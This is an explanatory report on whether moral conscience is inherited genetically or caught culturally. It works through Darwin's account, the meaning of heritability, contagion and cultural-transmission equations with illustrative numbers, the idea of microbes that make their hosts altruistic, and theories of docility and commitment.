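# Can Moral Conscience Be Inherited or Caught? What Models and Evidence on Cultural Transmission Show

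## What conscience is, and what inheriting or catching it would mean

Conscience is an inner pressure to follow a moral standard, whether or not anyone is watching. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conscience*, the philosopher Alberto Giubilini separates four meanings of the word: a person's knowledge of their own conduct, their moral beliefs, the motive to act on those beliefs, and the core commitments that make up their sense of who they are. The motive matters most to whether conscience can spread. Conscience would be inherited if this motive passed down a family line, and caught if it spread from one acquaintance to another, as an infection does. Moral beliefs pass easily through a sermon or a schoolbook, but it is much less obvious that the motive to act on them spreads with them.

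Conscience can also put a person at a disadvantage. A shop assistant who will not take from an unguarded till ends the year poorer than one who will. Natural selection favours traits that leave more offspring, and people tend to drop habits that do not benefit them, so one would expect evolution to have removed conscience, or individuals to unlearn it. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, point out that much of the literature on cooperation does not explain why conscience persists. Returning favours, building a reputation and punishing cheats all depend on the group knowing who did what, so they cannot reward or punish an act that nobody sees.

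Yet people sometimes behave well when unseen. Odouard and colleagues cite experiments in which participants could cheat in secret. Many stayed fully honest, and very few cheated as much as was in their interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) adds that players in anonymous games routinely cooperate even when they know they will play only once. Although these players are anonymous to one another, they may still care what the experimenter thinks, so the games are stronger evidence against pure calculation than for conscience.

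One answer to the puzzle is that conscience is useful precisely when others can't see what a person does. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner, in the Center for Humans and Nature's *Conscience in the Web of Culture*, doubts that a small hunter-gatherer camp needs it, because everybody there sees what the others are doing. She thinks the need grew when people began to form networks outside the local group, at some point in the last two or three hundred thousand years. The !Kung of the Kalahari maintain such networks by exchanging gifts, and they rarely divert a prized gift from the partner they meant it for, even when a better opportunity comes up. The dating is conjecture, and concern for reputation may also keep people from diverting gifts, since the partner could eventually hear about it.

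### Darwin's version of the question

The evolutionary form of the question goes back to *The Descent of Man* (1871), where Darwin proposed that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect came near to the human level. Darwin argued that social instincts are always present, whereas hunger or the wish for revenge is brief and hard to recall once satisfied. An animal with a good memory would compare the faded desire with the social instinct it had overridden, and feel regret or remorse. Language would then let the community tell each member how to act, and habit would strengthen obedience. The historian of science Piers Hale reads this account as a reply to Alfred Russel Wallace, who had denied in 1869 that natural selection could account for human morality.

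Darwin found it harder to explain how such a faculty could become common. A man ready to die rather than betray his comrades would often leave no children to inherit his nature, so selection within a tribe could hardly multiply men like him. Darwin offered two explanations. The first is that tribes with many such members would defeat tribes with few, which is a theory of inheritance with whole tribes as the competitors. The second, which is close to a theory of contagion, is that a man who risked his life for glory might do his tribe more good by his example than by fathering children who took after him.

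### Three things that could pass on separately

"Inheriting a conscience" can mean inheriting at least three things: a capacity to absorb moral standards, an internal enforcer of those standards, or the particular standards absorbed. Odouard and colleagues distinguish the first two and identify the enforcer with guilt and shame. People can feel these emotions in private and before they act, so the emotions can restrain someone who is only tempted. On the third, Giubilini compares conscience to an empty box that will hold any moral content. Darwin had made the same point by arguing that people reared like hive-bees would have a conscience, and that unmarried women among them would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

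Suppose a mother of three finds a wallet in an empty street, with cash and the owner's address inside. She returns it because keeping it would trouble her for weeks.

The eldest has learned his mother's rule about found wallets. He can recite it and thinks less of people who break it, but when he finds a wallet he keeps the cash and sleeps soundly. He has acquired the norm without the pressure to follow it. Her daughter is as prone to guilt as she is, but grew up mostly among friends who believe that finders may keep what they find and that nobody should ever inform on a neighbour. She keeps money she finds without guilt and lies awake after talking to the police. She feels the pressure as strongly as her mother does, but did not acquire her norm about wallets. The youngest has moved between towns all his life and soon adopts whatever the local rule is as his own standard, though he feels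 so little pressure to follow it that he will break it for a modest sum. The trait he shares with his mother is the capacity to absorb norms.

Psychopaths and Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn show a similar split between moral norms and the pressure to follow them. Some psychologists describe psychopaths as people without conscience, but Giubilini reports that their moral beliefs are often normal; they lack remorse when they act against those beliefs. Huck feels the normal pressure to do right, but his norms are appalling. He feels guilty about helping his friend Jim escape from slavery because the society that raised him counted Jim as somebody's property.

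Roughly speaking, many evolutionary writers attribute the capacity for conscience to genes and its norms to upbringing. Heyes (2023) disputes this division in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*. The view she criticises holds that natural selection built mental machinery specifically for learning norms, following them and punishing those who break them. Its defenders note that every known culture has norms and that three-year-olds already protest when a puppet does a task the wrong way. Heyes argues that genes provide general-purpose learning processes, which many species share, and that children build the machinery specific to norms by interacting with other people. If she is right, even the capacity for conscience depends partly on what each generation passes to the next through its conduct. She offers her account as a framework for testing the rival theories and does not claim to have settled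 the matter.

It is also unclear whether the pressure is a distinct kind of motive. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly finds a powerful case that people have a psychological system devoted to norms, but no convincing case so far that this system has its own motive. The pressure might instead consist of familiar emotions put to a particular use.

### Norms, internalisation and kindness

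A norm is a standard of conduct that most members of a group follow and expect others to follow. Norms cover theft and promises, but also how close to stand to someone in conversation. People internalise a norm when they come to follow it for its own sake, rather than for reward or from fear of punishment. Heyes repeats a standard example, the diner who leaves a tip at a restaurant he knows he will never visit again. Breaking an internalised norm may even take effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions research suggesting that people who have internalised the norm of promise-keeping need self-control to break a promise.

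A prosocial disposition is a lasting tendency to benefit others at some cost to oneself. It overlaps with conscience and is easily confused with it. A warm-hearted person may return a lost wallet because she pictures the owner's distress, without feeling obliged to, while someone else may return it grudgingly, out of duty, to an owner he dislikes. People can also feel bound by conscience to do things that benefit nobody. Darwin observed that a Hindu who had eaten unclean food might feel worse about it than about a theft. A study which finds that generosity runs in families is therefore evidence about prosocial dispositions, and applying it to conscience requires a further argument.

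### The routes

Genes pass only from parents to their child at conception, but people can learn from many others. Vertical transmission is learning from parents, oblique transmission is learning from other members of the older generation, such as teachers and aunts, and horizontal transmission is learning from peers. In the Center for Humans and Nature's *Culture is Conscience*, the anthropologist Robert Paul describes culture as a second channel of inheritance alongside genes. Cultural information can reach any number of people at once, and a person can take up an innovation in minutes. Paul thinks that parents and other caretakers usually instil conscience first, and that the child then extends it to the wider group.

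Learners are also selective. Researchers have proposed that people tend to copy what most people around them do, and what successful and respected people do. These tendencies would favour some norms over others regardless of merit.

Vertical transmission is hard to distinguish from genetic inheritance because both make children resemble their parents. Darwin had heard of upper-class families in which a desire to steal seemed to run, and he reasoned that, since theft was so rare among the wealthy, two or three thieves in one family could hardly be a coincidence. Even if he was right, relatives share a home and its habits as well as their ancestry. Darwin also believed that habits kept up over several generations could become hereditary, an idea biology has since abandoned, which made the two explanations even harder to separate. He recognized that if habits of virtue became hereditary, senseless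 customs such as food taboos should too, and he had found no evidence that they did.

### What "heritable" means

In everyday speech a heritable trait is one that parents hand down. In genetics, heritability is a statistic: the share of the differences between people in one population that goes with genetic differences. As a formula,

h² = V_G / V_P

where V_P is the variance of the trait, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average, and V_G is the part of that variance that goes with genetic differences. Suppose that scores on a questionnaire about guilt have a variance of 100, of which 40 goes with genetic differences. The heritability is then 0.4. Researchers estimate such figures by comparing relatives who share more or less of their genes and their upbringing.

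A heritability of 0.4 means that genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation between people in a population, not that genes supply 40 per cent of anybody's conscience. Genes cause people to develop five fingers on each hand, but the heritability of finger number is near zero because most of the variation comes from accidents. The capacity to absorb norms may be similar. If nearly everybody has about the same capacity, its heritability could be tiny even if its origin were entirely genetic.

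A high heritability estimate also does not mean that a trait is fixed. Height is highly heritable in rich countries, yet average height there rose markedly over the twentieth century as diets and health improved. Heritability also changes with circumstances. If every child received the same moral upbringing, upbringing would account for less of the variation in conscience, and the heritability of conscience would rise even though no one's genes had changed. For the same reason, an estimate from one population cannot explain why two populations differ. Darwin suspected that inherited moral tendencies explained the differences that people of his time believed existed between races. He admitted that the evidence was hardly sufficient, and a heritability estimate would not have provided the missing evidence.

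High heritability does not mean that a single gene is responsible either. Thousands of genetic variants contribute to height, nearly all with tiny effects, and a trait with as many parts as conscience is unlikely to be simpler. Some of the genetic effect may also depend on how other people treat the child. A child who cries easily when scolded may get gentler discipline than a bolder sibling, and if that gentleness shapes her conscience, a heritability estimate can count the effect as genetic.

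### Simple and complex contagion

"Catching" a conscience is a metaphor from medicine that covers two different processes. In simple contagion, one contact is enough to spread a trait, as with influenza or a piece of news. In complex contagion, a person needs contact with several others who already have the trait. For example, a worker may hear of a strike from one colleague but join only when five have walked out.

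A chance acquaintance can carry a simple contagion from one circle of friends to another. A complex contagion tends to stall there because people need contact with several carriers to catch it, so it spreads more easily in close-knit groups whose members know many of the same people.

A norm of returning lost wallets probably cannot spread by simple contagion, although the knowledge that some people return them can. A norm exists only where most members of a group follow it, so a newcomer has to see more than one person return a wallet before they can infer that there is a norm. Under Odouard and colleagues' definition of conscience, a person internalises a standard only if a majority of the group already keeps it.

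### Three tests for conscience as against copied conduct

Good conduct can spread without conscience. This report uses three tests of its own, not an established instrument, to tell the two apart. The conduct must continue when nobody is watching, when it requires a sacrifice, and after its source is gone. The source is whoever the person learned the conduct from, such as a parent, a teacher or a circle of friends.

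Copied conduct can fail all three. A clerk might take lost wallets to the reception desk because everyone in his office does. He hands them in when colleagues are around, the desk is close and the wallet holds little of value. Alone on a dark street, he would keep a wallet he found. He would also keep one in the office if it held a month's wages and he could pass it off as his own. When he moves to an office where nobody hands anything in, he stops. An observer who counted wallets at the first office would have recorded moral contagion, although the clerk had only adopted a routine that suited the company he was in.

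Each test counts against a different rival explanation. When people behave well unobserved, reputation or fear of punishment can hardly explain it. If they do so at a real loss to themselves, convenience alone is an unlikely reason. If the behavior persists after its source has gone, it is less likely to be imitation that needs a constant model.

None of these tests is enough alone. Darwin thought that dogs possess something very like a conscience, and cited the observation that a dog will not steal food while its master is away, but thorough training might produce the same restraint. People can keep up an easy courtesy out of habit for years after anyone has cared about it. The first test is hard to apply to believers, since a person who expects divine punishment thinks she is always being watched.

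The third test is in slight tension with Odouard and colleagues' account. They stress that conscience depends on other people, and that members of a community will not internalise a standard the community abandons. Somebody who moves to a town with worse manners and gradually adopts them might have had a working conscience all along, which has now taken on new content. So the test has to be whether a norm survives the loss of its source, not whether it withstands an opposing majority. A daughter who keeps returning wallets after her mother's death passes it. If she stops ten years later, in a city where everyone laughs at her for it, that shows her norms can change but leaves open how strong the pressure behind them is.

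## Mathematical models of how copied traits spread

Suppose that some people in a town hand in the wallets they find and the rest keep them. Each year, those who hand wallets in persuade a few acquaintances to do the same, while some of them give up the habit. All of them forgo the cash. Whether the habit spreads or dies out depends on how quickly people adopt it, how quickly they give it up, and how much cash they forgo, and a short equation can be used to calculate the outcome.

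### A costly habit that spreads by contact

Let p be the share of people who have the habit, the carriers. If people mix at random, meetings between carriers and non-carriers are proportional to p(1 − p). Contact converts people at a rate b, which adds b p(1 − p) to p each year. Carriers also lapse at a rate g, whatever the people around them do, which subtracts g p each year.

The cost, s, is a loss in survival or success, and it works by comparison. Carriers do worse than non-carriers by s. The average person does worse by only s p, since only a share p of people bear the cost, so carriers fall behind the average by s(1 − p) and their share shrinks by s p(1 − p). This may happen because carriers raise fewer children, or because people prefer to imitate the better off. Together:

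dp/dt = b p(1 − p) − g p − s p(1 − p)

where dp/dt is the speed at which the share of carriers changes. Without the last term, this is the textbook equation for an infection that leaves no immunity, such as gonorrhoea.

While carriers are very rare, 1 − p is almost 1 and the right-hand side is close to (b − g − s)p. The habit therefore spreads from rarity only if b is greater than g + s. It does not take over completely, because carriers run out of people to convert while each of them remains as likely to lapse as before. Growth stops when (b − s)(1 − p) equals g, which puts the final share at

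p = 1 − g/(b − s)

Epidemiologists express the same threshold as a reproduction number, the average number of new carriers that one carrier produces when the habit is rare. At that stage, lapses and the habit's disadvantage to carriers together remove carriers at a rate of g + s per year. A carrier therefore lasts 1/(g + s) years on average and converts b people a year, so the reproduction number is b/(g + s). The habit spreads if this number exceeds one.

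The figures below are illustrative, not measured. In all of them, g is 0.10 and s is 0.05, so the threshold for b is 0.15.

| Conversion rate b | Reproduction number | Final share of carriers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.8 | none |
| 0.16 | 1.07 | 9% |
| 0.20 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 0.30 | 2.0 | 60% |

At b = 0.30 and 60 per cent carriers, conversion adds 7.2 percentage points a year, lapses remove 6 and the cost removes 1.2, so the share of carriers stays constant. If one person in a hundred carried the habit at the start, it would take about 27 years to reach 30 per cent. At b = 0.12, the habit dies out from any starting point. Once it is rare, its share halves only about every 23 years, so a survey repeated after two years might well miss the decline.

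The equation does not include the benefit to the people who get their wallets back, so the habits of handing in wallets and spreading malicious gossip would follow the same curve if they had the same three rates.

The equation also includes only conduct, not the motives behind it, although conscience ought to affect the rates. An honest act that nobody sees costs the finder as much as any other but converts nobody. Conscience can, however, lower g, the rate at which people lapse. The clerk with the office routine lapses as soon as he changes jobs, whereas someone with a working conscience is much slower to lapse. With b at 0.12 and s at 0.05, cutting g from 0.10 to 0.04 turns extinction into a final share of about 43 per cent, so a trait that wins few converts can still become common if few of them lapse.

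### Parents, elders and stubborn minorities

Anyone can convert anyone in this equation, which makes it a model of horizontal transmission. The geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman, who gave the field its terms for the three routes, also modelled what children take from parents and other elders. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, set out a simple version in which every adult has one child and holds either trait a or its rival. A parent of type a passes the trait on directly with probability d. If that fails, the child takes after a random adult of the parent's generation, who is of type a with probability q, the trait's share of the population. The child therefore ends up with trait a with probability

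d + (1 − d)q

If type-a parents pass on their trait directly with probability d and parents of the rival type do so with probability e, the share q of type a changes at the rate q(1 − q)(d − e). Children whose parents fail copy a random elder, and the resulting switches between types balance out unless one type of parent fails more often. Even a small difference eventually lets one trait take over the whole population, as trait a does if 51 per cent of type-a parents and 50 per cent of the others succeed directly.

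Yet religious and moral minorities often last for centuries. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001), by the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier, explains this with a model in which parents choose how hard to try to pass on their traits. Parents in the model care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own values, so they prefer children who share their traits. Instilling a trait takes effort, such as spending time with the child, choosing a school or moving to another neighbourhood.

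The effort is worth more to a minority. A child whom the parent fails to persuade will pick up trait a from society anyway with probability q, so the parent's effort makes a difference only in the remaining 1 − q of cases. Let V_a stand for how much a type-a parent minds having a child of the other type, and V_o for the same feeling among the others. If the cost of effort rises with its square, the best choices are

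d = (1 − q)V_a and e = q V_o

Take V_a = 0.6 and V_o = 0.3, again as illustrations. When type a makes up a tenth of the population, its parents succeed directly 54 per cent of the time, while parents in the majority barely bother and succeed 3 per cent of the time. The minority still loses about 41 per cent of its own children. But it gains nearly 10 per cent of the majority's children, who are nine times as numerous, and so it grows. As it grows its parents relax and the others begin to worry, until the two efforts match at

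q = V_a/(V_a + V_o)

which here is two thirds. The population reaches that mixture from any starting point except complete uniformity.

Parents' choice of effort matters greatly for a trait that disadvantages its carriers, as conscience does. Bisin and Verdier consider traits whose carriers have fewer children. The less fertile type dies out if all parents are equally successful at instilling their traits, but it keeps a smaller share of the final mixture if parents choose their effort. Parents who care enough can preserve a trait that natural selection alone would remove. Some of their effort is wasted, because only the difference between d and e affects how the population changes. If the parents who try less stopped altogether and the others cut back by the same amount, the population would follow the same path.

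Minorities lose this protection when parents need their neighbours' support to pass on a trait. In a variant that the two economists named after the saying that it takes a village to raise a child, the child meets the parent and a random role model together, and the parent's teaching can take hold only if the two agree. Parents in a small minority rarely get that agreement. With quadratic costs and the same illustrative numbers, trait a dies out if it starts below one third and takes over if it starts above. So whether a rare moral outlook survives depends partly on whether children can learn it at home when the rest of the town contradicts their parents, which only evidence from families can show.

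These models allow only two types of people, but people also vary in how strict they are. The Bisin and Verdier review covers models in which a child's level of some trait is a weighted average of the parent's level and that of other adults. Averaging generally reduces differences until everyone is equally strict. In later models that include parental effort again, diversity can survive. In some of these, parents who expect peers to pull a child towards the average present themselves as more extreme than they are. In one such model, the population drifts further apart in each generation.

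In Bisin and Verdier's models, parents pass preferences to their children. A preference is closer to conscience than conduct is, because it guides choices that nobody sees. The models calculate what happens to a population if parents can instil preferences. Because they assume this ability, they cannot show that real parents have it.

### Conformity and tipping points

In the models so far, except for the village variant, a child or an acquaintance takes up a trait from one person at a time. Conformist transmission means copying the majority more often than its share of the population alone would predict. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson put it into a formula in the 1980s:

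p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here p′ is the share of carriers in the next generation and D, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the bias. The formula follows from assuming that each learner observes three people picked at random. An unbiased learner adopts the trait with probability 2/3 after seeing two carriers and 1/3 after seeing one. For a conformist, these probabilities are 2/3 + D/3 and 1/3 − D/3. If all three people agree, both kinds of learner copy them. Adding up these cases, weighted by their probabilities, gives p′.

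The factor 2p − 1 is negative when p is below one half and positive when p is above it, so one half is a tipping point. With D = 0.3, a trait that 60 per cent of people hold rises to 61.4 per cent in the next generation, and one that 40 per cent hold falls to 38.6 per cent. Conformity alone always eliminates a new trait that starts out rare, so a single honest family in a town of cheats cannot spread honesty if its neighbours learn only by conforming.

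Conformity also protects traits that are already common, even costly ones. If carriers bear a cost s, as in the wallet equation, the tipping point rises to roughly 1/2 + s/(2D), which is 58 per cent with s = 0.05 and D = 0.3. Above that level, conformity outweighs the cost. Two towns with the same kinds of people and the same temptations can therefore settle on opposite norms and keep them. Theories of group selection need this kind of lasting difference between groups.

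Complex contagion also produces a tipping point, though not necessarily at one half. If people take up the wallet habit only after meeting two carriers, the conversion term becomes b p²(1 − p). This shrinks faster than lapses do as p approaches zero, so no conversion rate is high enough for the habit to grow from a few scattered carriers. With b = 0.60, g = 0.10 and s = 0.05, the habit dies out if fewer than one third of people have it at the start and settles at 75 per cent if more do. If a norm depends on people seeing several others keep it, its origin needs a different explanation from its persistence, such as a close-knit group of founders.

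### When the person helped becomes a helper

None of these equations gives a trait any credit for the good it does. Evolutionary theory has a famous way to do so. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping can spread if

C < B × r

where C is the cost to the helper, B the benefit to the recipient, and r their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Help for relatives often reaches other copies of the same gene. Strangers who meet at random have an r of zero, so in a well-mixed population the gene disappears.

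Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, found a cultural counterpart that works among strangers. Young people in their model start with the behaviour of a parent or of another adult. They then pair off at random. A cooperator gives up C so that its partner gains B, which is larger, and a defector gives nothing. Afterwards each person may copy someone of the same age, and the copying succeeds with probability T. With probability α the person copied is the partner from the exchange, and otherwise it is a random member of the population. If both behaviours are equally easy to copy, cooperation takes over from any starting share when

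C < B × αT/(1 − T)

The fraction replaces r in Hamilton's rule. Its numerator, αT, is the chance that the person helped will then copy the helper. If that happens, the help raises the success of a new cooperator, who will bring up children as cooperators. The denominator, 1 − T, is the chance that the helper has not meanwhile switched to defection. A helper who has switched bears the cost as a defector, so the cost lowers the success of defectors.

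With α = 0.5 and T = 0.4, the fraction is one third, so cooperation spreads if the benefit is more than three times the cost. To test the condition outside a perfectly mixed population, Cohen and colleagues simulated 10,000 individuals on a grid, each interacting with and learning from eight neighbours. There α is 1/8, so with the same T the benefit must be more than twelve times the cost. The simulations agreed well with the formula.

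The resemblance to Hamilton's rule breaks down once one behaviour is easier to copy than the other. Write T_h for helping, T_d for defecting and v for the chance that a child takes after a parent. Helping then spreads from rarity if

v C(1 − T_d) < v B α T_h + (T_h − T_d)

The last bracket does not involve anyone's welfare. If people never copy the partner they dealt with, α is zero, B drops out, and helping can spread only if it is transmitted more easily than defecting. Small differences in transmissibility have a large effect. With a benefit of 1.3, α = 1/8, T_h = 0.4 and children who always take after their parents, helping can spread at a cost of up to about 0.11 when T_d is also 0.4. If T_d rises to 0.435, the limit drops to about 0.05.

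When defection is copied more readily than cooperation, the two may coexist. Cohen and colleagues examined what happens in this case if α, which governs how much people learn from their partners, can evolve. They found that any variant that reduces this learning can invade. As such variants accumulate, cooperation declines towards zero, although everyone would have been better off keeping it.

Although its cooperators help whoever they meet without tracking reputations, which looks promising, this is an awkward model of conscience because cooperation spreads most easily when individuals hold on to it least. The example of the clerk and his office shows the same pattern. The condition for cooperation to spread gets easier to meet as T rises, and a high T means that people readily drop their behaviour for someone else's. At T = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the fraction is 2, above the maximum relatedness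 of 1, and four out of five cooperators who try to copy a defector stop cooperating.

### Microbes that would make their hosts generous

The same mathematics had already appeared in a theory of actual infection. In *Microbes can help explain the evolution of host altruism*, Lewin-Epstein, Aharonov and Hadany (2017) proposed that natural selection might favour microbes that make their host animals help others. Every host in their model carries one of two kinds of microbe. One kind makes its host give another animal a benefit B at a cost C to the host, and the other has no effect on behaviour. Hosts meet at random, and during the same encounter either microbe may spread to the other host and replace the one there. Offspring inherit their parent's microbe.

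A helpful host does not need to recognise its kin, because the microbe may infect the recipient and so make it kin in the microbial sense. If both microbes jump with probability T, the helpful kind spreads when C < B × T/(1 − T), which is the cultural condition with α = 1. At T = 0.25, the benefit must exceed three times the cost. A gene for helping, which cannot jump, never spreads in the same well-mixed population. On a grid, genes for helping could sometimes persist, but the helpful microbe persisted under a wider range of conditions and could spread from a patch of four hosts.

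Hosts would gain by resisting such a microbe. Lewin-Epstein and Hadany (2020), in *Host–microbiome coevolution can promote cooperation in a rock–paper–scissors dynamics*, gave the hosts a gene for resistance that also reduces fitness. If resisting reduces fitness more than helping does, all hosts end up helpful. If it reduces fitness less, the population can cycle. Resistant hosts replace the helpful ones, and the microbe that causes helping can no longer influence its hosts, so a rival that spreads between hosts more easily replaces it. Resistance then has no benefit and declines, which leaves hosts that the first microbe can influence again. In finite simulated populations, these cycles often drove helping to extinction unless mutation or spatial structure preserved it.

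All this assumes a microbe that makes its host help others to the host's own detriment, passes to the recipient during the encounters in which the help occurs, and can displace the microbes already living there. Nobody has found such a microbe in any animal. The nearest observed case is in bacteria. Quanta Magazine's *Can Microbes Encourage Altruism* (2017) describes an experiment at Paris Descartes University with plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria exchange. Certain plasmids made the bacteria that received them secrete proteins that destroy nearby antibiotics, protecting the whole colony.

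The evidence in animals concerns sociability, which is very different from accepting a loss to help another. *Limosilactobacillus reuteri normalizes gut microbiota dysfunction and social deficits of rat offspring* reports that gut microbes from healthy young rats made the offspring of stressed mothers more sociable. *A gut (microbiome) feeling about addiction* reports that mice raised without any microbes were less sociable than normal in some studies and more sociable in others. Mice that received low doses of antibiotics before and soon after birth grew up less sociable and more aggressive. But the biologist John Bienenstock, who ran the experiment, told Quanta Magazine that the drugs might have acted on the brain directly.

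The human evidence is closer to morality but does not show altruism. Falkenstein, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the gut microbiome composition on social decision-making*, gave 51 people a supplement of gut bacteria and fibre for seven weeks and 50 others a placebo. Before and after, participants played a game in which one player offers to share a sum of money and the other can accept or refuse. If the offer is refused, both get nothing. The supplement group became more willing to refuse unfair offers of 30 to 40 per cent. Refusing costs the player money and punishes unfairness, but it benefits neither player. The two groups had also differed before the trial, despite random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Because participants got the bacteria from a supplement, the trial did not test whether a taste for fairness can pass from one person to another.

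If a microbe that made its hosts generous were found, those hosts would pass all three tests for conscience. They would help when unobserved, when they lost by helping, and long after the animal that infected them had gone. But they would not be following a standard, and antibiotics might end their generosity. The tests can be used to distinguish conscience from copied conduct, but distinguishing it from a prosocial disposition requires evidence about why someone helps.

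### Whether ideas are copied at all

The French anthropologist Dan Sperber has argued since the 1980s that ideas, unlike microbes, usually change when they pass from one person to another. People build their own thoughts from the words they hear and the behaviour they watch, using what they already know and expect. The resulting changes tend to go in predictable directions. For example, someone who hears a rambling folk tale will retell a tidier one. Sperber and others who share his view call the forms towards which such changes lead "attractors". They argue that traditions last mainly because many minds rebuild them in similar ways, and that faithful copying is a rare special case.

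The objection applies especially to conscience. A boy who sees his mother return a wallet may conclude that one should return lost property, that one should return it if there is an address inside, or that his mother likes to be thanked. He cannot see her discomfort at the thought of keeping the money. If he comes to feel something like it, he has produced the feeling himself from her conduct, her remarks and whatever capacity for guilt he has, a process that the conversion rate b leaves out.

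Modellers have replied that population equations do not require exact copies. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, and Robert Boyd argued in 2002 that strong attractors can even make the simple models more accurate. If people's reconstructions always end up near one of a few forms, the population behaves almost as if it had a few discrete traits, and who learns from whom again determines which form becomes most common.

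The wallet equation can include a bias of this kind with one more term. Suppose each year a fraction m of non-carriers develop the habit by themselves, because minds like theirs tend to derive it from other lessons about property. This adds m(1 − p) to the right-hand side. In the earlier case of extinction, with b = 0.12, g = 0.10 and s = 0.05, setting m to 0.02 keeps the habit going at about 29 per cent. So the reply is right on the technical point that the equation can include the bias and that its effect can be calculated.

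But much of Sperber's point still holds. The reproduction number in that example is still 0.8, too low for contact alone to sustain the habit, yet more than a quarter of the town has it. An observer who saw that the habit was widespread and that carriers had often met other carriers could easily conclude that it was contagious. Testing that conclusion would require measuring how often people take up the habit without having met a carrier.

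## Models of how conscience itself evolves and persists

The wallet equation includes the rate at which people lapse but doesn't explain it. People with a working conscience lapse slowly, but they give up every wallet they find, so a theory of conscience has to explain why their numbers have not dwindled. Some theorists argue that conscience is a side effect of a useful readiness to learn. Others argue that it attracts honest partners, that it benefits people in groups that punish free riders, or that groups with more of it outcompete groups with less.

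### A readiness to learn that brings costly norms with it

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon set out the learning explanation in 1990. He used "docility" to mean a tendency to accept what other people teach and recommend. A docile child learns which berries are poisonous without tasting them. She also accepts that she must share her food, because nobody has the time or knowledge to check whether every lesson serves the learner.

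Let X be the number of children a person would otherwise have, d the gain from docility, c the cost of the altruistic norms that docile people absorb, and A the benefit that everybody gets from living among altruists. The expected numbers of children are then

docile: X + d − c + A

not docile: X + A

Everybody receives A, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and docile people leave more children whenever d, the gain from docility, is greater than c, the loss from altruism. If docility brings 0.3 extra children and altruism takes away 0.1, docile people still have 0.2 more children than others, although altruism is purely a loss to them. Simon compared this loss to a tax on the gains from docility. Society can demand more altruism until the loss equals the gains, and beyond that point docile people begin to die out.

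In 2003 the economist Herbert Gintis turned the idea into a genetic model, in which one gene gives its carriers the capacity to internalise norms. The gene spreads because some norms benefit the person who keeps them, as a norm of cleanliness might. Altruistic norms then "hitchhike" on the gene, since its carriers can internalise those too. But carriers would absorb a pointless or cruel norm just as readily, so Gintis added competition between groups to explain why the internalised norms that require sacrifice tend to help others.

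Odouard and colleagues object that many altruistic acts obviously disadvantage the person who performs them. Copying the majority is a good way to choose between uncertain options because it pools many people's experience, but a hunter doesn't need other people's experience to see that risking his life could kill him. A learner who was docile about which berries to eat but ignored norms that were plainly to his disadvantage would gain d without losing c, so such learners should take over the population.

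One possible reply is that people acquire the pressure before they can sort through what they are taught. In *Prospects for a dual inheritance model of emotional evolution*, the philosopher Stefan Linquist argues that parents shape guilt and shame in the first years of life, before a child can reflect on what she is learning, and that the effect is hard to undo later. One of his examples comes from Ifaluk, a Micronesian island where the anthropologist Catherine Lutz studied *metagu*, an emotion resembling shame. Children there are supposed to show *metagu* when a visitor enters the house. If a child keeps misbehaving, a woman of the household dresses up as a ghost that eats children and appears at the edge of the compound. The child leaps into the nearest adult's arms, and the adults repeat the word *metagu* while the child is still afraid. Linquist interprets the ritual as linking an inborn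 wariness of strangers to breaking norms.

Linquist also draws on a study by the psychologist Grazyna Kochanska, who rated toddlers for anxiety, watched how their parents dealt with misbehaviour, and measured the children's proneness to guilt five years later. Parenting style made no difference to guilt in the calmer children. Anxious children whose parents gave bare commands became unusually prone to guilt, while those whose parents asked them to consider other people's feelings became less prone than average. Natural selection could therefore change guilt through either the child's temperament or the parents' habits. But Kochanska did not measure genes, and Linquist only conjectures that guilt-prone people leave more children where cooperation matters.

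### A conscience that others can detect

In a 1987 article, the economist Robert Frank asked whether Homo economicus, the purely self-interested person of economic theory, would want a conscience if he could choose his own preferences. Frank thought he might, provided other people could tell that he had one. A shop owner who cannot watch the till wants an assistant who would not steal even if they could get away with it. Someone who would feel terrible about stealing can credibly promise this, while someone who calculates afresh each time cannot. This argument is known as commitment theory, because the emotion commits a person to behavior they would otherwise abandon when tempted.

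The advantage comes from being chosen as a partner, so it does not depend on anyone seeing the honest act. Wiessner's !Kung gift partners, who live too far apart to watch each other, would need this kind of trust.

Suppose two honest partners earn 4 each, two cheats earn 2 each, and a cheat paired with an honest person earns 6 and leaves the other with nothing. Anyone can give up 1 to find out whether a stranger is honest. An honest person who checks finds an honest partner and earns 3. One who picks a partner at random earns 4h on average, where h is the share of honest people, so checking is worthwhile only while h is below three quarters. Below that level, honest people check and earn 3, cheats can pair only with each other and earn 2, and honesty spreads. Above it, nobody checks, cheats do better than honest people, and honesty declines. The population settles at about three quarters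 honest, and cheats never disappear because they can exploit honest people who trust without checking.

The theory depends on how well people can detect a conscience. Honest people would take over if checking for one took no effort, and they would die out if checking never worked. Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported in 1993 that people who had talked with strangers for half an hour could predict better than chance which of them would cheat in a one-off game for money. This is encouraging, but judging a fellow volunteer is easier than judging a practised swindler.

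Cheats gain by faking the signs, which constantly threatens to make the signs unreliable. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* applies a similar argument to foragers who depend on sharing meat and honey. Even a calculating forager would do well to prefer partners who find sharing rewarding in itself, and that preference could drive the evolution of increasingly trustworthy partners. But foragers can't see each other's motives, so only costly signals of them are reliable. Sharing through several hungry seasons, for example, is better evidence of a person's motives than talking about sharing.

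Commitment theory also explains a narrower conscience than most people have in mind, because partners want loyalty to themselves. A gang of thieves benefits from a member who would never betray the others, just as a shop owner benefits from an honest assistant, but neither gains if that person also returns wallets to strangers.

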